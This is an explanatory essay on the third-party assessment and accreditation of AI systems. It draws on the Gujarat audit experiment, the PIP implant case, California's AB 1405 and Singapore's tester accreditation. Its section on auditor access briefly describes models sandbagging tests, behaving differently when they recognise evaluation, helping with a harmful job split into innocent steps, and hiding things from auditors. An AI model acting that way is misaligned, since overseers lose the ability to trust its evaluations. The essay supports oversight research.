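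Defenders of the arrangement reply that reputation keeps assessors honest, because a certificate is worth little once buyers know that its issuer passes everyone. But this works only if buyers can tell a strict assessor from a lenient one, and to the hospital, the lenient firm's certificate looks just like the strict firm's. The earlier example of two competing verifiers used invented figures for the value of leniency, but real ones are available from environmental auditing.

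### Factory audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the western Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

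The scheme already had several of the protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and required them to requalify every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

However, nobody trusted the results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 ($800), so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator treated its review of the reports mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, and lost.

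The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
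4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for dust and soot that fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
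| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Share of readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot. The colleges found that 59% did.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. A firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the factory than when the factory had hired it. (When the researchers compared each firm's readings with the colleges' instead, the difference was in the same direction but too noisy to be conclusive.) The regulator had certified these firms, yet the same firm could be honest or dishonest depending on who hired it and who checked its work. This is a problem for accreditation, which approves a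 firm as a whole.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, readings at factories under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Capping a few extreme readings roughly halves the effect. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed a factory's behaviour where its owners had reason to expect the regulator to penalise them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

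Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have colluded with the colleges.

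### What TÜV did not check at PIP

The breast implant scandal was a different kind of failure, because the French courts treated the assessor as both at fault and a victim of its client's fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also approved the design.

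EU law required TÜV to inspect PIP periodically and make sure the company followed its approved quality system. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine the implants or read the maker's business records. However, if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

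PIP began filling implants with an unapproved gel in October 2002. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. Its staff removed the unapproved gel from the purchasing database but left the figures for the approved gel unchanged. TÜV's auditors examined the purchasing department in November 2004 and did not notice that PIP had bought too little approved gel to fill the implants.

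The auditors also gave PIP notice of their visits, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel beforehand. One French court found that TÜV had never made an unannounced visit to any PIP site, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. Another held that "the slightest unannounced inspection" would easily have revealed the fraud, Medical Xpress (2017) reported. TÜV did not test the implants either. TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify procedures and that PIP ran a sophisticated fraud. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010.

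The courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In January 2021 an appeal court in Versailles found that TÜV had not breached its duties, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. A month later the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model, according to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties, but sent the question of damages to another court because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.

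Final compensation began only in January 2026, when a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The women's lawyer expected further rulings over the next two years. Claimants outside France have mostly lost. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* lists dismissals in Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain.

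EU rules changed faster than the lawsuits progressed. The European Commission issued a recommendation (available from the legal database Lexaris) that set benchmarks for unannounced audits because notified bodies interpreted the old rules differently. The case also heavily influenced the revision of the medical device directives, as Mezher reported in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (2017). The regulation the EU adopted in 2017 required notified bodies to audit makers unannounced at least once every five years.

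PIP is weaker evidence than Gujarat about the effect of payment, because the courts in these rulings did not find that TÜV was careless because PIP was its client. An assessor that the state had picked at random could have followed the same routine and missed the same fraud. But unannounced visits annoy clients, and an assessor that wants to be hired again has little reason to do more than the law requires.

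### Remedies that change who hires the assessor

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign assessors and pay them from a common fund. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment and studies of car inspections, in which owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones. They suggest that a regulator or an accreditation body could choose the auditor. The EU will assign assessors for the AI systems that the Commission supervises directly, but the makers of those systems will still pay them.

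Assigning assessors to companies has drawbacks. An assessor needs time to understand a company's systems, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in complex fields. Choosing randomly between two qualified assessors also changes little if both expect to work for the same few companies later. The official who assigns assessors could also send a harsh one to a company the government dislikes.

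A fixed fee matters because an assessor whose fee doesn't cover the tests will be tempted to skip them. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have helped without re-checks, since auditors could have kept the money. They also think re-checks would have been weak without assignment, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. Copying only one part of the reform would therefore probably not produce the same results.

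### Remedies that leave the company in charge

Rotation forces a company to change assessors after a few years. In one study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, assessors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. But the evidence that rotation helps is mixed, because each new assessor has to learn the business. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false readings, probably because the next auditor also depended on the factory for its fee.

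Another remedy is to ban assessors from selling other services to their clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees as well as audit fees from Enron, the energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues also cite a study of private garages that test car emissions, which found that garages with more to sell their customers were more likely to pass cars that should have failed.

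After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a similar board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would monitor auditors and decide what an audit has to cover. It could also require auditor rotation, punish auditors who break the rules and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

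The best evidence for a board is a study which found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat finding that auditors are more accurate when somebody may check their work. Companies would still choose and pay their auditors under a board, as American public companies do.

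Liability gives an assessor a reason to be careful even if no regulator is watching. The PIP breast implant case shows how slowly this can work, and the outcome for each woman depended on the country where she sued. Liability could also drive assessors out of the market. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) warned that the risk of paying damages would put more strain on a system already short of notified bodies.

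Gujarat's auditors kept reporting false readings for more than a decade, despite the threat of losing their certification.

Accreditation normally includes some of these remedies. Accreditation bodies observe some audits, forbid certifiers from advising the companies they certify and can withdraw their approval. They don't normally choose the assessor, set the fee or repeat the assessor's measurements afterwards. Observing an audit is a weaker test than repeating the measurements, because the assessor knows the observer is there. Of the American audit schemes that *Outsider Oversight* surveys, six let the audited company choose and pay a private third party. All six require accreditation, but only two require auditor rotation.

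### California's registry of AI auditors

California adopted a mixture of these remedies in AB 1405, which became law in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the final text and several earlier versions that differ on important points.

California's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit unless they are on the registry. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. A voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 audit therefore probably isn't covered, unless a state law comes to depend on it.

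Registration requires much less than accreditation. An auditor lists its business details, the state laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds and the standards it applies, and explains the basis for any claims it makes about its methods. It doesn't have to pass an examination or be accredited. The registry must carry a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

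The rules on conflicts of interest are more demanding:

- An auditor may not audit a client if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
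- Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while it lasts.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier version of the job rule barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an auditor can begin talks about a job with the triage tool's maker within days of auditing the company. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient, even if neither side has mentioned it yet.

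The ban on self-review may also be hard to apply. For each fault, an auditor must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably fix it. The next year, the same firm might have to judge whether its own advice worked. The law is unclear on whether recommending a control counts as designing it. Auditors working under ISO/IEC 42006 avoid this problem because they may not recommend solutions.

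Auditors must keep their reports, and the evidence behind them, for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency keeps these complaints for as long as the auditor is registered and ten years after. An auditor may not stop employees from reporting misconduct or punish them for it. This protection is valuable because employees are often the only people who know that a firm skipped a test. The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency gives it a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem.

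Licensed accountants have to register, but if their work meets their own professional standards, the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence. It also treats them as meeting its requirements on the report's contents, as long as the report covers the same subjects. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The exception spares accountants from following two sets of rules, and their profession has long experience with conflicts of interest. But it also covers the large accounting firms, which sell consulting as well as audits, and the Arthur Andersen scandal happened in a profession that already had rules on independence.

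Registration fees could also be a problem for small auditors. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If a hundred registered auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a small specialist firm might not be able to afford.

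| Remedy | Ordinary accreditation | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else chooses the assessor | No | No |
| Fixed fees or a common fund | No | No |
| Ban on assessing one's own work | Yes, through the ban on consultancy | Yes, with separate rules for accountants |
| Rotation of firms | Not normally | No |
| Independent repeat of the tests | Not normally | No |
| Loss of status | Yes | Yes, after notice |
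| Payment to people harmed | Left to national law | Not addressed |

So California's rules cover what the auditor does outside the audit, while the company still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. The agency can adopt additional professional standards on independence, which might include rotation. The ten-year records would make it easier to repeat an auditor's work, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

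### A trial for AI assessors

An experiment like the one in Gujarat could test whether accreditation is enough. Hiring software would suit it, because a second team can repeat a bias audit on the same applicant data. A city or state could randomly assign 160 tools to four groups. In two groups, employers would choose and pay the auditors. In the other two, the government would assign the auditors and pay them from a fund. Within each pair, one group would use accredited auditors and the other unaccredited ones. A separate team would then recalculate every result.

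With 40 audits in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Gujarat's, where false passes fell from 29% to about 5%. Detecting a fall from 15% to 5% with the same probability would take about 140 audits in each group. If the accredited auditors whom employers chose were as accurate as the assigned ones, critics' argument about payment would be much weaker. If assigned auditors were accurate with or without accreditation, governments should probably spend their money on assignment and re-checks.

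Too few companies develop the most advanced AI models for a trial like this. A government could instead have two assessors examine the same version of a model, one hired by the developer and one assigned by the government, and compare their reports. It would also need to know how often two assigned assessors disagree with each other. If they often do, a difference between the hired and assigned assessors' reports might have nothing to do with who paid them.

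## What can an assessor measure in an AI system?

Two honest assessors can test the same triage tool and disagree because one used records from a city hospital and the other from a rural one, or because one counts a heart attack ranked at level three as a miss and the other counts only levels four and five. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could expose auditors' false reports because both measured the same pollutants at the same factories. AI assessors often have no common way to measure a system, which makes it hard to accredit the assessors.

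An accreditation body that visits a blood laboratory can watch staff follow a written procedure, inspect their calibration records, and compare the laboratory's answer with the known contents of a sample. These checks depend on a method that different people can repeat. If every tester improvises, the accreditation body can check little beyond qualifications and paperwork.

A repeatable method can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a laboratory runs the triage tool on the same 5,000 patient records every time and always gets the same score. If the "correct" urgency in each record is the level a nurse chose at the time, the score measures how often the tool agrees with nurses. If those nurses tended to underrate heart attacks in women, a tool that did the same would score well. The accreditation body could confirm that the laboratory ran this test properly, but doctors, a standards committee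 or a regulator would have to decide whether it was the right test.

There is often no agreed test for AI systems. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *Ethical AI Governance*, reviewed 34 papers on evaluating whether AI is trustworthy and found that criteria and metrics varied even between similar methods in similar industries. Fully automated tests were most developed for fairness, which already had established metrics, but a person still had to decide what counted as fair.

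### Records, scores and rare disasters

Documents and processes are the easiest things for an assessor to check. Two auditors who check whether a clinician approved each of ten updates to a triage tool should reach the same count. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit consists largely of such checks, and an accreditation body can judge fairly well whether a certifier does them properly.

Performance tests need more agreement in advance. The assessor has to choose the cases, decide what counts as a correct answer and run enough cases for the result to be reliable. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a repeatable method has to specify how many times to ask it, with which settings, and who or what grades the replies.

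When a harm is rare and severe, an assessor usually has no failures to count. Nobody can wait to see how often a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so testers examine what might lead to that harm, such as the model's knowledge of biology and how easily a user can get past its safeguards. One successful attempt is enough to show that the model can do something dangerous, but fifty unsuccessful attempts may only show that the testers prompted the model poorly. Two competent assessors can read the same results and disagree about the risk, and an accreditation body has no correct answer to check their judgments against.

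### What a clean test proves

Even a simple performance test proves less than its score suggests. Suppose the triage tool misses heart attacks at an unknown rate *p*, and the assessor tests it on *n* independent cases. The chance that it gets them all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the assessor solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound.

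If an AI system misses none of 300 heart attacks, the assessor can say only that its miss rate is probably below 1%. A few misses would raise that limit substantially.

| Misses in 300 heart attacks | Rate in the test | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

If the government's limit were a 2% miss rate, missing exactly 2% of the test cases would be far from proof that a tool met it. To prove that with 300 cases, the tool could miss only one. The cases must all be heart attacks, so if one emergency patient in a hundred had one, the assessor would need the records of about 30,000 patients.

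Testing quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If a doctor needed ten minutes to grade each answer, grading three million would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 people working for a year. An automatic grader is much cheaper, but it makes mistakes too. If it notices only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 300 trials with no detected failures show a rate below about 2%.

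Whether a bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on the system's use. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a month could fail in 10,000 of them if its failure rate is 1%.

### Why chatbot tests are seldom random samples

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Trials of a chatbot rarely meet either condition, because the testers usually write the questions. A test made of single, well-written questions leaves out patients who misspell drug names, omit the symptom that matters, or mention chest pain twenty messages into a conversation about something else.

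The questions may also be near copies of one another. An assessor could get 300 trials by wording each of 30 scenarios ten ways. If the chatbot passes or fails all ten versions of a scenario together, the assessor has only 30 independent trials, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate below about 10%.

People who attack a chatbot don't behave like a random sample of its users. Someone who wants it to reveal another patient's records can try a thousand wordings and needs only one to work. The failure rate in ordinary conversations is therefore almost useless for estimating how long a successful attack would take.

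An assessor can solve part of the problem by drawing a random sample from the logs of a chatbot already in use. But a new product has no logs, and the patients in old ones may not have agreed to let an outside firm read them. The assessor can also have people use the system under more realistic conditions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by NIST, the American standards agency, that included field testing and used annotated dialogues and tester questionnaires to assess AI applications. Such testing should reveal more about real use than a fixed list of questions, though the results will depend more on who the testers are.

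### BSI's test of finished applications

Commercial testers have started to sell performance tests. BSI's test for language models covers chatbots, summarisation tools and systems that look up documents before they answer. Biometric Update reports that the test can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance to the context, toxicity and summary quality.

BSI tests the finished application rather than just the model underneath. That is sensible, since a hospital could build its chatbot on an excellent model but connect it to an outdated leaflet on drug doses, and a test of the model alone would miss the error. The customer's prompts, data and safety filters also affect the answers.

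The customer receives an evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* promises to test against "clearly defined, measurable criteria", but some criteria are easier to define than others. Graders can check a drug dose against a reference book, but they may disagree about whether a blunt reply to an anxious patient is toxic. The customer should therefore ask how the graders decided, how many questions they used and where the questions came from.

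BSI also advertises the test by pointing to its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations, which cover audits of management and not measurements of a chatbot's answers.

### Singapore accredits the testers

Singapore has made the main attempt to accredit firms for the testing itself, through the AI Verify Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The foundation announced the programme in May 2026 and launched it in October. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

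The programme is for firms that offer technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, so selling testing software isn't enough. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists what a firm has to show:

- It can carry out the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing language model applications.
- It has a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
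- Its finances are sustainable.
- It has the staff and capacity to do the work.
- The business it declares matches what it can actually do.

Only the first of these directly concerns measurement. The others help a buyer avoid a firm that might go out of business during a contract, but a solvent firm can still run a poor test.

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. Free accreditation keeps small specialists in the market and means the foundation doesn't depend on fees from the firms it judges. But the foundation also wants the testing industry to grow and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, so it may find it awkward to fail a firm it would like to promote.

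The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation was not meant to suggest that "one firm can test everything". Each firm is accredited only for the kinds of testing it has demonstrated, so a hospital has to find one accredited for the risk it is concerned about.

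The foundation says that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe. The tests address a defined set of risks, and exclude emergent risks, differences between the test and the real deployment, and problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. The results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test, not to later updates. The buyer is responsible for accepting any remaining risk. Many of the failures that a hospital would care about fall under these exclusions, so the accreditation is most useful to a buyer who reads them.

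The foundation did not invent the method from nothing. Between March and May 2025, it paired companies that used generative AI with specialist testers, and more than 30 organisations took part. By May 2026, according to GovInsider, the testing programme that grew out of this had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors. That is a useful amount of experience, though a small basis for saying what good testing looks like in any one sector. (CREST, which accredits cybersecurity firms, released its own accreditation for security testing of AI in August, as Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited* notes.)

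IMDA published a second starter kit in October for AI agents, which use tools and take actions for a user. Under this kit, testers identify the risks, design realistic tests, analyse the logs, and keep monitoring and retesting the system. They have to examine all the steps the agent took as well as its final result. An agent asked to book a scan might open another patient's file, book the scan correctly, and pass any test of the appointment alone.

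### A prototype for checking process and outcomes together

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to combine interviews about how a team built an AI system with checks on how well the system works. They describe their prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a paper for a June 2026 conference. NIST and a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

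An assessor first identifies the managers and developers responsible for the system, its users, and the people it affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage, beginning with the decision to use AI, and collects the data, code and documents. Using a scoring table, the assessor then rates the process and the outcome separately at every stage, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade is for systems the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

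The researchers tried the method on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The other, still in testing at a public agency, was meant to improve how staff allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, then asked six experts what they thought of the method after a ten-minute presentation.

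The interviews revealed problems that a performance test would probably have missed. A manager said the company had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. Another employee called this "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected the people who needed help, but had no way to find out.

Some of the people interviewed struggled with the questions. One user of the housing tool doubted their answers had been helpful and thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. Most of the experts found the method sound and easy to learn, but three thought errors could arise, for example because assessors would judge the same evidence differently. One expert found it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering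 for a third-party assessment.

The trial is weak evidence that the method works. The researchers applied it themselves, so nobody knows whether another team would have given the same grades. They did not collect data on the systems' outcomes, such as how accurate the models were. They therefore tested only the half of the method that deals with process, which assessors already know how to do. They acknowledge the small scale and the missing outcome data, and say that outsiders often have difficulty getting such information unless a law requires companies to provide it.

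### How much the assessor gets to see

An assessor who can only type questions into a chatbot has black-box access. They see the answers but not the instructions the company gave the model, the filters around it or the results of earlier tests. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous question, the assessor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. They need a version without the filters to find out, and the company's internal test logs to learn whether it published only its best results.

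*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits of the most advanced AI companies by how deep the auditors' access goes. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in more auditing. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" are still useful because the paper lists what an audit at each level would miss.

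| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may detect | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system from the outside, with some filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled prompting, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
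| 2, moderate | Some internal workings, samples of test logs, safety documents and staff | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Every model in full, and any decision, over several years | Most concealment | Tampered monitoring tools and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Everything, down to the hardware, with several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

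The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be ready by mid-2026, and the third and fourth no earlier than 2027. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Deeper access matters partly because an auditor who examines only one of a company's systems can miss risks elsewhere in the company. A company may have a well-protected public chatbot and a less restricted internal version with permission to do more. An auditor who tests only the chatbot will learn little about the internal version. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous when combined. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with a harmful job when a program splits the job into many innocent-looking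 steps.

More access also helps auditors investigate "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. Recent models more often recognise that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

Accreditation doesn't make up for missing access. Even a competent auditor at the first level takes most of the company's statements on trust. A certificate would be easier to interpret if it stated the level. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason. Companies have legitimate reasons for caution, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Auditors can reduce that risk by working on company premises or inside secure computing environments. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such environments, though only on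 small systems that were not in commercial use.

California Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether evaluators should be embedded inside companies that develop the most powerful AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The group was also to advise on whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. Embedding would give evaluators something like the third level's continuous view, if the company gave them enough access.

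### Would two assessors get the same answer?

Standards writers are working on common methods. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The standard is intended to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). A separate ISO/IEC guide to designing assessment schemes for AI systems was still a draft in the autumn, open for comment until 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

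Assessors who follow the same published method may still disagree. Laboratories in other fields check for this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. Singapore could do this with its five accredited firms by freezing one version of a hospital chatbot, giving every firm the same access, and keeping them from seeing one another's results.

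The organiser would have to allow for chance differences between firms' results. If the chatbot gave unsafe advice in 3% of conversations and two firms each tested 300, one could easily find 6 failures and the other 12. If one found 5 and the other 30, their methods almost certainly differed. The organiser could also plant answers that doctors know to be wrong among the transcripts and count how many each firm noticed. That would show whether a firm reported no failures because the chatbot was good or because the firm missed them, and how far to correct the 3/*n* bound.

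Agreement between firms would still be weaker evidence than predictions that match what happens, because firms that all relied on the same starter kit could miss the same fault. For common failures, the hospital could compare the firms' predictions with a random sample of real conversations from the following months, graded by doctors who hadn't seen the reports. No such comparison is available for a catastrophe that has never happened. The closest substitute is probably for a company to deliberately weaken one safeguard in a test copy of its model and see which auditors find it.

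## Can an assessment stay valid while the system changes?

A certificate can stay in force after the maker of a triage tool has replaced the version that the assessor tested. Whether an accredited certifier's follow-up visits make up for this depends on how often they happen and whether the certifier examines the tool or only the company.

### The three-year cycle

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management system certificate lasts three years. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the year of renewal, with the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. Before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole management system again and decides whether to renew it.

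Surveillance audits are smaller than the initial audit. The auditors review complaints, earlier failures, the company's internal audits and any changes, and check a sample of the rest. Between visits, the company has to report major changes to its organisation or processes, and the certifier can visit at short notice to look into a complaint.

However, a new model does not normally change the management system. If the maker follows its own procedure for approving updates, it can replace the whole model without affecting its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

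### Modified systems under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the assessment applies to the system, and a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the maker did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the maker specified in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

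The triage tool's maker could therefore commit to a plan to retrain the tool every six weeks on new records from the same hospitals, test it on a fixed set of cases, and release it only if it missed no more than 2% of heart attacks. Updates within the plan would not need a new assessment. Letting the tool send patients home before a nurse has seen them would need one, because that changes its purpose.

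Unplanned updates are harder because the maker has to judge whether each one affects compliance, and often it can't tell without running most of the tests a new assessment would involve. If a notified body issued the certificate, the maker must report any update that affects compliance, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Makers of most systems on the Annex III list may assess themselves, and those who do make that judgement alone.

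The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and keep their logs. So a law can require continuing checks just as a private scheme can, although under the Act the maker does most of the checking.

### Eight or nine versions between visits

Suppose the maker updates the triage tool every six weeks, releasing eight or nine versions between yearly checks. If a fault is equally likely to arise at any time, the average time until the next check is half the interval, which is 26 weeks for yearly checks and 6.5 weeks for quarterly ones.

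This assumes that the next check always catches the fault. If each check catches it with probability *q*, and checks are *T* weeks apart, the average delay is

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The second term is the time lost to checks that miss the fault.

| Time between checks | Average delay if every check catches the fault | Average delay if each check has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 26 weeks | 39 weeks |
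| Three months | 6.5 weeks | about 10 weeks |
| Six weeks | 3 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| One week | 3.5 days | about 5 days |

If the hospitals that use the tool see 100 heart attack patients a week between them, a fault that raises the miss rate from 1% to 2% causes one extra missed heart attack a week on average. If each check has an 80% chance of catching the fault, there will be on average about 39 extra misses before it is caught under yearly checks, and about 10 under quarterly checks.

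An 80% chance of catching this fault takes a lot of data. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of cases needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the old miss rate and *p*₂ the new one. With 1% and 2%, *n* comes to about 2,300, and every case has to be a heart attack. The hospitals would need 23 weeks to see that many, by which time the maker would have released three newer versions. Live results alone therefore can't show in time whether an update made the tool worse.

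The assessor can avoid this problem by running both versions on the same stored records. If the new version makes all the old version's mistakes and some new ones, about 800 records are enough. The number needed gets closer to 2,300 the more the two versions' mistakes differ.

Testing every version can still raise false alarms and miss a slow decline. Even if no update changed the miss rate, each comparison would have a 2.5% chance of making an update look significantly worse, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be nearly 20%. If each of nine updates added 0.1 percentage points, the miss rate would rise from 1% to 1.9%, but comparing consecutive versions on 2,300 cases each would flag any one increase only about one time in twenty. An assessor should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one originally certified.

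### What continuous auditing needs

In continuous auditing, the assessor, or software the assessor has checked, examines evidence while the system is running. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, sets out much of what this requires in its *Response to Consultation*. The response went to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that had asked for comments on how banks and other financial firms should adopt AI.

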